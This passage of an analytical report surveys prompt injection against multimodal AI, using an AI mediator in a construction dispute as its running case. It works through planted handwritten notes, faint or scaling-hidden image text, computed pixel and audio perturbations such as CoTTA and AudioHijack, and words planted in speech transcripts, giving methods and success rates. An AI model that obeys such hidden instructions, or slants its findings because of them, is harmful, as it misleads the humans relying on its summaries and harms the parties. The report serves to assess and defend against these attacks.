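The percentages are correct answers, so a lower figure means the note misled the model more often. Handwritten notes misled the two commercial models slightly less often than typed ones did, and the two open models slightly more often. That gives little reason to expect handwriting to protect a mediator, at least when the writing is clear. But a single misleading word is much easier to read than a sentence of instructions in a foreman's scrawl, and a label contains no instruction for the model to follow.

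Handwritten labels can strongly affect a model's answers when the picture is hard to judge. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues studied the notes that pathologists write on glass slides. They asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o about tumour stage, lymph nodes and mutations. Without labels, average accuracy on the three tasks ranged from 31% to 64%. With false handwritten labels it fell to zero for every model, and with true ones it rose to between 84% and 100%. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference overall. The researchers also asked the models to flag anything suspicious, but false labels clearly raised the number of flags on only one of the three tasks.

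These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. A capable model can see that a clock isn't a taxi, so it has good visual evidence against the sticky note. Whether a faint crack is structural is more like a question about tissue, because the picture alone leaves the model unsure. If someone has chalked "cosmetic only" next to the crack, those words might decide the model's answer, whether they came from an engineer who inspected it or from someone with a stake in the result. Blurring the chalk would remove a forged note, but it would also remove an engineer's real opinion.

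### A note in the diary margin

Suppose the diary entry for the day of the pour records the site manager saying, "Pour today, don't wait." In the margin beside it, someone has written an instruction for any AI system reviewing the page to treat the entry as reliable. Both are in the imperative, so a filter that looked only for commands would flag the manager's words, which are the builder's main evidence, along with the note in the margin.

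| Cue | Order to the builder | Note to an AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The foreman or the crew | Whoever summarises or judges the file |
| Action wanted | Work on site | A conclusion about the evidence |
| Ink | Usually the pen used for that day's entry | Possibly another pen |
| Date | Fits the pour and the concrete delivery | May presuppose a dispute that had not begun |
| Place | In the entry, or beside the line it amends | Wherever there was room |

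The addressee is the most telling cue. A foreman writing on the morning of a pour has no reason to address software that will weigh his diary months later. Naming the reader also seems to make a note more effective. In a small trial, Ling and colleagues told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count stoplights in a picture that also contained a command to answer "No". All four obeyed when the command was addressed to Nova, two obeyed when it named no one, and none obeyed when it was addressed to Bob. The wording most likely to work for the builder would therefore also be the hardest to explain away.

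The date can be nearly as strong a clue. If a note in the margin refers to a mediation but the entry dates from before the floor cracked, someone added the note later. A genuine order to pour should match the concrete delivery tickets and the date of the voicemail.

Ink and position are weaker evidence. A second pen may mean only that the foreman came back later to add a time. A low-resolution or black-and-white scan may hide the difference in ink, so the owner should ask for the original diary. Honest writers also run out of space and continue in the margin. Schaus and Ronval list such answers as a limitation of their grading system, which shows the model only a crop around the printed answer box. Cropping the diary the same way would exclude the planted line, along with any real amendment next to it.

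A person comparing the two lines would probably notice all of this, but a model may not give the physical cues much weight. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs source in text. If the same is true in images, a model could give a line in the margin more authority because it is worded like an operator's instructions, whatever the ink or position suggests.

The builder could also avoid the most revealing cues. A line reading "site manager accepted the risk" contains no instruction, is not addressed to anyone and looks like any other diary entry. If it is false, it may mislead a human neutral as easily as a model, and exposing the error will depend on the original book and on what the foreman and the site manager say about that morning.

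## Image content that only the model perceives

The builder can object to a note taped to a column because anyone can see it. The owner would run less risk with a photograph that looks ordinary to people but contains something the mediator's model responds to. That might be text too faint to notice, text that appears only when software shrinks the image, or small pixel changes that spell out no words. Each requires editing the file, so comparing it with the original on the phone would expose the change.

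### Faint and distorted text

The simplest way to hide instructions from people but not from a model is to put white text on a white page. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes InkJect, a demonstration that the security company DeepKeep announced in July 2026. The attacker hides instructions in an image and stores the image in a public software repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The hidden text made the model also build a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access, and nothing alerted the developer.

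DeepKeep found GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 susceptible. It said success rates varied between models but gave no figures. DeepKeep sells AI security, so it has an interest in alarming results. InkJect is evidence that faint text can work on recent models, but a mediator's operator can't tell from it how often such text works.

In Repeat-After-Me, text with almost no contrast worked only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues lowered the contrast in steps, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped making the exact tool calls at a level where GPT-5.5 still made 13% of them. These results suggest that faint text is a serious risk with some models and a small one with others, at least when the attacker needs exact output.

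A model can read text too faint for a person to notice because it receives the image as numbers. If the paper has a brightness of 255 and the letters 250, a person looking at a screen would miss the difference, but it is still in the data. Whether the model can use that difference depends on how its vision encoder was trained. A person can make the letters visible by raising the contrast in a photo editor, but only someone who already suspects the page is likely to try.

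DeepKeep also skewed its text or distorted the perspective. The models still read the instructions, but they were missed by scanners that rely on optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into typed text. The mediator may therefore find text in the slab photograph even if the operator's scanner finds none.

According to DeepKeep, some of the models would have flagged and refused the same attack in typed text. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that most models obeyed commands in page images far less often than typed ones. The results are compatible if developers have trained models to recognise typical attacks in text but not in pictures. Liu and colleagues used fixed commands that models had little reason to follow, whereas DeepKeep's instructions resembled part of the developer's project.

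### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Software may shrink the slab photograph to about half its width, or to about an eighth at a low-detail setting, before the model receives it. The software usually computes each pixel in the smaller picture as a weighted average of some of the original pixels it replaces. An attacker who knows the weights can adjust the original pixels so that words appear only in the smaller picture.

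Suppose the software turns each four-by-four block of pixels into one pixel. The table shows two neighbouring blocks in a dark corner of the photograph. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The attacker has brightened only the four middle pixels of the left block.

| | Left block | Right block |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Row 2 | 20, 60, 60, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
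| Row 3 | 20, 60, 60, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Row 4 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| New pixel, plain average | 30 | 20 |
| New pixel, bicubic interpolation | 71 | 20 |

A plain average makes the left block only slightly brighter than the right. Bicubic interpolation, a common resizing method, gives the middle pixels much more influence. In one standard version, the four middle pixels have a combined weight of about 1.27 and the twelve outer pixels about −0.27. The left block becomes 60 × 1.27 − 20 × 0.27, or about 71, which is brighter than any pixel in the block. By repeating this across the dark corner and leaving some blocks unchanged, the attacker can form dark letters on a lighter background. A person looking at the full-size photograph would see at most some grain in the shadows.

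Earlier researchers had hidden content in images that appeared only when older vision systems shrank them to a fixed size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, used this effect for prompt injection against commercial products. A user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The shrunken copy contained an instruction, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's e-mail address. The setup automatically approved every action by the connected service, so the user had no chance to refuse.

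The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and the Genspark assistant. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one. A human neutral with a similar display would check the AI mediator's summary against a picture that the model never received.

Trail of Bits published demonstrations without success rates, and the attack has practical limits. Software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, so the researchers had to send each product test patterns to work out which implementation it used. A disputant could do the same with a public product but would find it harder with a tribunal's private system. The published method for bicubic resizing also needs large dark areas, which the slab photograph might have and a white diary page would not.

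The amount of shrinking matters too. When a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 512, each new pixel replaces about 61 old ones. Plain bicubic interpolation uses only 16 pixels to calculate each new one, so most of what a person sees has no effect on the image the model receives. Shrinking the photograph to about half its width uses nearly every pixel and leaves much less room to hide a message. GPT-6 Astra at original detail doesn't shrink the photograph, so this attack doesn't work there.

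Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and warns against relying on a supposedly safer resizing method. In a dispute, a size limit could force the owner to shrink the photograph before filing it, which might lose the crack anyway. Trail of Bits also recommends showing users the exact image the model receives, which suits a mediator better because anyone who opens that copy can read the hidden words. A later talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the attack to other ways of preparing images, such as reducing the number of colours.

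### Computed perturbations

Opening the model's copy doesn't help against a perturbation that contains no letters. To compute one, the attacker chooses an answer and searches for small pixel changes that make the model more likely to give it. In symbols, the problem is:

**Choose δ to maximize P(y | x + δ, q; θ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.**

Here *x* is the list of the photograph's pixel values, δ (delta) is the list of changes to those values, and δᵢ is the change to one value. The desired answer is *y*, and *q* is the rest of the model's input, including the mediator's prompt. The model's weights are θ (theta), and *P* is the probability that the model gives *y*. The bound ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any value. Because a language model produces one token at a time, *P* is the product of the probability of each token in *y* given the tokens before it.

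An attacker with access to the weights can calculate whether slightly increasing each pixel value would make *y* more or less likely. A program moves every value a little in the direction that makes *y* more likely, cuts back any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A colour photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 36 million values, so tiny changes can have a large combined effect. The same kind of search works on sound.

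If each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. On rough concrete, most people would miss the change or take it for slight camera noise. On the blank margin of a scan, an enlarged view might show faint mottling. Changes this small can still remove evidence such as a faint crack. If the concrete has a value of 128 and the crack 112, darkening the concrete by 8 and lightening the crack by 8 makes both 120, and the crack disappears for people as well as for the model.

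Many experiments use a bound of 16 or 32. At 32, a pixel value can change by up to an eighth of the full range, and careful viewers are much more likely to notice the grain.

### Slanted but coherent answers

A perturbation that always produces the same sentence would be easy to notice, because the sentence would rarely fit the mediator's question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, looked for perturbations that change the answer's slant but keep it relevant to the question. Of the published attacks, this one comes closest to biasing a mediator without anyone noticing.

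They had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each of 15 images and answer them with a chosen slant. They then solved the problem above for many pairs of *q* and *y* at once, using 40% of the questions, and tested the result on the others. The attacker therefore didn't need to know the user's exact question. Each image took one to three and a half hours to compute on one or two graphics processors.

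In one example, a user showed the model LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asked how the drop might affect investors' confidence. LLaVA normally said it could hurt confidence. When the chart was perturbed to elicit a positive sentiment, LLaVA described the drop as a chance to buy at a lower price. An AI mediator might similarly describe the crack accurately and then call it a normal result of curing.

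The table shows how often answers had the desired slant before and after the attack, with a bound of 32.

| Desired slant | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |

A separate model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the original image, so the slant usually left them coherent. The perturbation sometimes worked better than typing the instruction. With MiniGPT-4, a typed request for a Republican slant succeeded only 22% of the time, half as often as the hidden one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation reaches abilities of the underlying language model that later training had suppressed.

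These results don't show that the attack would work as well on a current mediator. The three models are old and small, and they could not reliably read even plain black text on a white background. Negative slants mostly failed on two of them. Reducing the bound from 32 to 16 cut MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers from 44% to 26%. The larger bound also changes the image considerably, with altered images scoring about 0.35 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

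The perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 also slanted answers from other open models, but not from GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test. GPT-4o gave positive answers to 28% of questions without the attack and 23% with it, and its rate of negative answers barely changed. A party who wants to slant a commercial mediator needs another way to transfer the attack to it.

### Building the attack on another model

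An attacker without the mediator's weights can use open models as surrogates. These are often vision encoders without a language model, which can't write answers, so the attacker instead looks for a δ that moves the exhibit's vector towards the vector of some target, such as a picture of the desired words. The attacker hopes that the mediator's own encoder will represent the altered exhibit similarly.

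In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed an attack of this kind, CoTTA. It adds the target words to the middle of the image as a faint overlay and strengthens them with a perturbation. The overlay and perturbation together change no pixel value by more than 16. The attack adjusts the size and angle of the words as it searches, using three open encoders as surrogates.

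The researchers tested two tasks, each with 100 images. When the user asked for a caption, the attack aimed to make the model recommend something, such as a particular web search. When the user asked a school science question, it aimed to make the model answer "None of the above".

| User's task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a caption | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |
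| Answer a question | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |

In a larger caption test with 1,000 images, the success rates were 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini. An attempt counted as a success if a language model rated the output's similarity to the target above 0.3 out of 1. Average similarity in the smaller caption test was only 0.25 to 0.35 on the three vulnerable models, so many "successes" must have been loose resemblances. In the question test, the average similarity scores nearly matched the success rates, which suggests that the models usually gave the dictated answer. Giving a dictated answer is closer to making a false finding than running a web search is.

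Both parts of the attack contributed. GPT-4o's caption rate fell from 74% to 54% without the faint words, and to 22% when the program stopped matching the exhibit to a picture of the target words. The faint words alone had little influence unless the user asked about text in the image.

A perturbation can also make text readable to a model that previously found it too blurred. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* describes a Cisco experiment that followed tests of letter size and blur by Balakrishnan and colleagues. The researchers used four open models to compute changes to images of text that had failed as attacks. Some of the changed images became readable to commercial models but not to people or OCR software. eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* reports that the success rate on heavily blurred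 images rose from 0% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-4o's overall rate rose less because its safety training led it to refuse most of the requests that became readable. A mediator couldn't rely on such refusals, because an instruction to describe a crack as cosmetic doesn't look harmful. How often the model can read the hidden text may therefore matter more for mediation than how often it obeyed Cisco's requests.

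CrossMPI instead tries to change which question the model answers. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the user asked an ordinary question about a photograph. The attack left the typed question unchanged but perturbed the photograph, aiming to make the model respond as if the user had asked "What is the animal in the picture?" about a picture of, for example, a sheep.

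To do this, the researchers looked for the layers where a model combines the picture with the question. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's internal state and checked how the classifiers' accuracy changed with the prompt. In the middle layers, accuracy changed little when the question was reworded but a lot when its meaning changed. The program then made the internal state in those layers resemble the state produced by the attacker's question and picture, while raising the probability of the attacker's answer.

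Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded 99% of the time on the surrogate model they had used to compute the perturbation. On other models it succeeded 66% of the time on average, with a perturbation bound of 16. That average covers six open models and no commercial ones, and it uses the best surrogate for each target, which a real attacker might not know in advance.

The average combines very different success rates across models. On everyday photographs from one dataset, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on BLIP-2 and about 90% of the time on three related models. On Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different design, it succeeded only 13% of the time, and at most 29% of the time on the other two datasets. BLIP-2 and its related models share image-reading components, so their high rates are weak evidence that the attack would transfer to an unrelated model. In a separate test on related models, the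 attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time with a bound of 8.

### Conflicting evidence on transfer

In Repeat-After-Me, Chen, Tsai and colleagues directly tested whether perturbations transfer to current models. They tried an existing attack, ARE, which uses four versions of the CLIP encoder as surrogates. They also built a stronger attack, TransferEns, using three small open models that accept images of any size and write answers. Both attacks could change the image without limit. Both had a 0% success rate on all three commercial and all three open models, whether the goal was to reveal private data or to make an exact tool call.

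They also retested CoTTA. It revealed private data in at most 1% of cases and triggered the right tool call in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none on the other five models. These rates are far below those Ding and colleagues reported, but the models were newer and the output requirements were much stricter.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the failures. A classifier with K labels has only K possible answers, so a perturbation has a fair chance of pushing a second classifier towards the same wrong answer. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens can give N^L different answers of L tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 answers of 20 tokens. Small differences in how two models divide text into tokens, format a conversation or choose the next word can stop the second model from giving the exact intended answer, and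 the user's request also makes a different answer more likely.

This explanation applies less to findings, which don't need exact wording. Attacks that only change what the picture appears to show transfer much better.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses five open models to alter one photograph so that its vectors resemble those of another. The program compares the two images as wholes, and also groups the vectors for small patches into ten clusters, which it matches between the images. It gives less weight to clusters without a good match, since these may be specific to one model. During the search it varies brightness and colour balance so that the result depends less on any one model.

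The researchers then asked commercial models to describe each altered image in at most 25 words. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o judged the description similar enough to that of the target photograph. With a bound of 16 and 1,000 pairs of images, the attack had an average success rate of 75% across six commercial models. In August 2026 they tested five newer models, and the average was 67%. Rates ranged from 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate on Claude Opus 5 was 76%, so the resistance of Claude 4.5 to CoTTA did not carry over to this kind of attack on a later model.

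| Attack | Output required for success | Success on commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| ARE and TransferEns | Exact tool call or a private detail | 0% |
| CoTTA, retested by Chen, Tsai and colleagues | Exact tool call or a private detail | 0% to 10% |
| CoTTA, original tests | A set phrase or something similar | 2% to 82% |
| Jia and colleagues | A description of the target photograph's subject | 56% to 82% |

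The rows come from different models and tests, but they suggest that a perturbation can carry the general content of a picture between models much more easily than exact words. A likely reason is that encoders trained on similar pictures and captions learn similar vectors, while the wording of an answer depends more on the language model behind the encoder. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary browser interfaces, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

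In this attack, the owner could use a photograph of a badly cracked floor as the target. The builder could submit a second photograph of the same floor and use a picture of an intact floor as its target. Neither would need to include an instruction, so telling the mediator to ignore commands in exhibits would have no obvious effect. A human neutral would notice if the mediator reported a dog on the warehouse floor, but might not question a report that a narrow crack was wide.

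It's not clear that the method can make a change as fine as turning a narrow crack into a wide one. Jia and colleagues counted broad changes of subject, and their descriptions were very short. Widening a crack requires a smaller shift, which might make it easier, but encoders can represent small details poorly, and a change in one crack may barely alter the vector for the whole image. The test images were also only 224 pixels square, while an exhibit may be thousands of pixels wide and may be resized in ways the attacker doesn't control.

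### When the tribunal's model is public

Transfer is a problem only for an attacker who lacks the mediator's model. A tribunal might choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to keep confidential files on its own computers. A party that knows which model the tribunal uses can download the same weights and compute the perturbation directly. The 0% scores in Repeat-After-Me don't apply in that case, because they measure attacks built on one model and used on another. The relevant figure is closer to the 99% that CrossMPI achieved on its source models.

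That figure comes from older models and simple goals, such as naming an animal. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the user's prompt. A disputant usually won't know the mediator's prompt or everything in the other party's file. The method behind the self-interpreting images partly solves this by preparing for many questions at once, but the tests used one image at a time, without a bundle of conflicting evidence.

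The tribunal could train its own private version of the model, so that an attacker would have only a similar model to work with. The evidence on whether attacks transfer between similar models is mixed. TransferEns used small models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families and failed on larger models from both. CrossMPI did well between models that share image-reading components. On one dataset, it succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL about 21% of the time when the surrogate was the earlier Qwen2-VL, compared with 9% to 11% for less similar surrogates. Private training that changes only the language model might therefore stop an attack that needs exact words, but leave the mediator open to one that changes how the image encoder represents the photograph.

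## Instructions in audio recordings

A recording can carry an instruction as audible speech or as a perturbation that most listeners miss. The builder could edit the site manager's voicemail to add a sentence at the end telling any AI system to treat the message as an order. A party who knows that someone is recording a call could instead say the sentence during the call, and the recording would then be authentic even though it contains the instruction.

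Which attacks are possible depends on whether the AI mediator reads a speech recogniser's transcript or takes the audio directly.

### Spoken instructions

Plainly spoken instructions in a recording can make a model's answers less accurate even when the model doesn't follow them. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked two small open models questions about sound clips in which a synthetic voice had been inserted, telling the model to output a random string. The smaller model complied fully in 8.5% of cases and at least partly in 18.4%, but its accuracy on the real question fell from 61% to 26%. The larger model's accuracy fell from 67% to 32%. In the same tests, printed instructions pasted beside an image lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only about nine percentage points.

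An operator who looked only at the attack success rate would therefore underestimate the harm. A party who must hand over a damaging recording may gain simply because the mediator can no longer understand it.

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success making models obey. Without access to the models' weights, they mixed a spoken command into a recording of a user's spoken request and played the result to 11 models that could call simulated tools. They disguised the command in ten ways, some of which left it audible but hard for a person to understand.

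| How the command was disguised | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Audio | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Dialect | 71% | 53% | 56% |
| Changed speed | 79% | 37% | 42% |
| Noise-like texture | 74% | 45% | 49% |
| Whisper | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| All ten methods | 69% | 50% | 49% |

The two studies' results probably differ so much because the user's request reached the model in different ways. In the tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, the user spoke, so the model had to treat speech as a possible source of commands and choose between two voices. Hong and colleagues gave the user's request separately from the recording. A mediator that receives typed instructions and treats the voicemail as an exhibit is closer to Hong and colleagues' setup, while one that lets the parties speak to it during a hearing is closer to that of Liu, Li and colleagues.

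A low attack success rate can also mean that a model processes audio poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest injected commands, 27% on average, but it completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

In a listening test on a commercial AI phone, twenty volunteers often noticed a voice but didn't understand it when the command was in a dialect or a foreign language, or at an unusual speed. The owner can more easily work out what was said than these volunteers could, by replaying a thirty-second voicemail many times or having a stray phrase translated.

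### From hidden commands to AudioHijack

Researchers began hiding spoken commands when voice assistants were much simpler. In 2017, DolphinAttack put a command on an ultrasonic signal that people can't hear, and imperfections in the device's microphone turned it back into speech. This method suits live attacks better than exhibits, because the microphone records the recovered command at frequencies people can hear. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) traces a second line of work, in which small computed changes to audio make a speech recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018, and CommanderSong hid commands in music the same year. Later attacks still worked when played through a loudspeaker, were harder to hear, or worked on any speech without being recomputed.

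These attacks targeted a transcript or a simple command. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered sounds to make conversational models include instructions in their answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe that work as a proof of concept on two models, with changes that people could hear. Their attack, AudioHijack, published in April 2026, is the most thorough test so far of whether a recording can control such a model without alerting the user.

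The attacker in AudioHijack changes only the recording and never sees the user's request, but does have the model's weights. The attacker writes a sentence for the model to include in its answer, and a program searches for changes to the sound that make the model produce it. The sentence works like the dictated openings in Repeat-After-Me. In simplified form, the program solves this problem:

**Minimize the average over c of [−log P(r | x̂, c)] + α‖x̂ − x ∗ h‖ + β max(κ − W, 0).**

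Here *x* is the original recording, *x̂* the altered one, *r* the dictated sentence and *c* a user's request. The first term is small when the model is likely to produce *r* whatever the user asks. The second keeps the altered recording close to a copy of the original with ordinary room echo, where *h* is the echo pattern and ∗ applies it. *W* measures the model's attention to the recording, which is how heavily it weights the recording's tokens when choosing each next word of *r*. The third term penalizes any *W* below the threshold κ. The constants α and β set the importance of the second and third terms.

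Averaging over many requests lets the attack work without knowledge of the mediator's prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues computed each altered recording using 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. On one model, recordings built for many requests succeeded on new requests more than 77% of the time, compared with 18% to 65% for recordings built for a single request, depending on the goal and on whether the program also steered attention. With only 20 sample requests, the success rate was still at least 64%. A disputant could easily write 20 plausible questions about a voicemail.

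Models that turn sound into discrete codes are harder to attack because a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the code the same, so the attacker can't calculate which changes would help. AudioHijack gets around this by treating each code as a weighted blend of all the codes during that calculation.

The researchers tested 13 open models with between two and nine billion parameters. The attacks had six kinds of goal: making the model say it couldn't hear the recording, refuse the user's request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona or misuse a tool. Average success on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%. Only SpeechGPT resisted well, with success rates of 15% to 42% depending on the goal. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to its having only 1,000 audio codes, which gives an attacker fewer ways to alter the input. The other two models that use discrete codes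 have more than 16,300 each. Apertus 1.5, which was not among the 13, has 4,096.

### Hiding the change in an echo

A clap in an empty warehouse produces a pattern of echoes that depends on the room's size and surfaces. Software can apply such a pattern to any recording to make it sound as if it was made in that room. AudioHijack starts with a pattern measured in a real room. It cuts the recording into pieces about a fifth of a second long and applies a slightly different version of the pattern to each, and these differences make up the attack. It then smooths the joins and restores the original loudness.

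Older methods add computed noise, which can sound like electronic interference. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the methods by signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the recording's power relative to the power of the change on a logarithmic scale. A higher ratio means a smaller change. For speech, the echo method scored 29.3 decibels, so the recording had about 850 times the power of the change. Two versions of the noise method scored 9.9 and 22.2 decibels, or about 10 and 164 times.

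However, the comparison favours the echo method. The researchers measured the noise methods against the original recording but measured AudioHijack against a copy that already had ordinary echo. The 29.3-decibel figure therefore excludes the echo itself, which a person comparing the voicemail with the original might notice at once. The researchers ran no listening test. The figures show that the altered recording is close to one with ordinary echo, and someone who has never heard the original may well accept it as such a recording.

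In the slab case, an echo would sound natural if the site manager called from the half-built warehouse, but odd if he called from his car.

### Short messages and long meetings

The voicemail is long enough for the attack. For every type of goal, attacks on the open model Voxtral-Mini succeeded at least 63% of the time with an altered recording of 7.5 seconds, and at least 75% of the time with one of 10 seconds, which gave the attacker more sound to alter.

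A party could also hide a short altered passage in a recording of a long site meeting. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on clips from company earnings calls, altering 15 seconds of each to try to make a model output a reply that it couldn't hear the audio. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%. Computing the 15-second change for the longest clip took less than two hours on two graphics processors.

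These results come from Gemma-3n, the smallest model in the study, and from a single goal. They suggest that other material in the model's input weakens the attack. A mediator's file would also contain written arguments, a photograph and a diary page, so an altered voicemail might work less well there than on its own. But the ten-minute clip shows that an attacker can offset some of this effect by altering more of the recording.

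### Transfer to commercial agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. They developed the recordings using open models and sent only those that had worked on those models. The table gives the share of these recordings that also worked on the commercial agents.

| Goal | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
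|---|---|---|---|
| Say it can't hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The high rates for the first two agents are unsurprising, because the attackers had open versions of the same models. Voxtral Small is a better test of transfer because it uses the same audio encoder as the open model behind the attack but a much larger language model. The success rate for the phishing goal, which required an exact link, dropped to 14%, while the refusal and persona goals still succeeded more than half the time. Exact wording also transfers worse than general content in image perturbations.

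None of this shows that a recording built on Voxtral would work on Gemini or GPT. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that AudioHijack doesn't transfer well enough between models, especially those from different families. As with images, the danger is greatest when the tribunal uses an open model or a service closely based on one.

The falsehood and persona goals are the most relevant to mediation. A biased finding is a false statement that the model makes with apparent confidence, and a persona affects how the model talks in general, as a bias towards one party might. But the tests used claims that the Earth is flat or that ice cream improves memory, and the personas of a pirate and a cat, all of which a human neutral would notice.

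A false statement about the voicemail could be easier to maintain than one that contradicts general knowledge. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected the planted falsehood later in the conversation because it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Their training would not conflict with a claim that a particular site manager gave an order one morning. Nobody appears to have tested whether an altered recording can make a model favour one reading of an ambiguous remark.

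Another attack on direct audio models makes them keep generating output. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes a white-box method of suppressing the token that ends a model's answer, though compressing the audio file may greatly weaken the attack. It would be of little use to a disputant who wants a favourable finding.

### Planting words in a transcript

AudioHijack can't directly influence the answer of a mediator that reads transcripts, but an attacker can target the speech recogniser instead. Liu, Innuganti and Yan computed a sound about one second long that makes a recogniser begin its transcript with a sentence nobody said. The rest of the transcript is more or less normal. The same sound works in front of any speech, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say.

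Researchers computed a separate sound for each of 13 open speech recognisers, including several versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and the planted sentence appeared in 97.6% of transcripts on average. They then tested three recognisers by playing versions designed to withstand room acoustics through a loudspeaker near the microphone, while other speech was playing. The sentence appeared 91.5% of the time. The attack is especially suited to recognisers like Whisper, which predict each word partly from the words before it, so a false start can influence what follows.

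A second version replaces the whole transcript. It makes the recogniser output the planted sentence and then the token that marks the end of the transcript, so the software never transcribes the real speech. This worked 93.4% of the time on eight recognisers. Raina and colleagues had earlier used the same principle to make Whisper produce an empty transcript. A party who must disclose a damaging recording could try to make its transcript stop before the damaging part.

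Liu, Innuganti and Yan also planted a sentence in a transcript made by an AI note-taking tool. They played the sound shortly before the end of a recorded meeting, and the transcript gained a line saying that next week's meeting was cancelled. The language model that summarised the transcript reported the cancellation, although no participant had mentioned it. An AI mediator summarising a site meeting could make the same mistake about who approved the concrete pour.

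The attack leaves clues that its success rates don't reflect. The researchers shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn, but listeners rated their naturalness between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real sounds. On Whisper models, the sound also caused errors in the genuine part of the transcript, amounting to 10% to 21% of its words. In a demonstration with a voice assistant, Zoom's transcription of the same conversation did not contain the planted words. This is only one case, but it suggests that a sound built for one recogniser may not affect another. Liu, Innuganti and Yan did not measure transfer to commercial services.

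Other research looks for changes that are harder to remove or that transfer better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) searches among natural-sounding conversions of the speaker's voice instead of adding noise. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) presents a transferable attack. In one example, Whisper Large transcribed a ten-word sentence about a woman walking round a park as a passage about the Olympics and a free world. The word error rate was 250%; it can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

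Anyone expecting a voicemail about concrete would see that this transcript was wrong. Another method in the same comparison changed only "she" to "he", an error rate of 10%. In a dispute, the smaller error could do more harm. If a site manager asked "you pouring today?" and the recogniser transcribed it as "you're pouring today", his question would become a statement, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

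### Hearing an instruction and reading it

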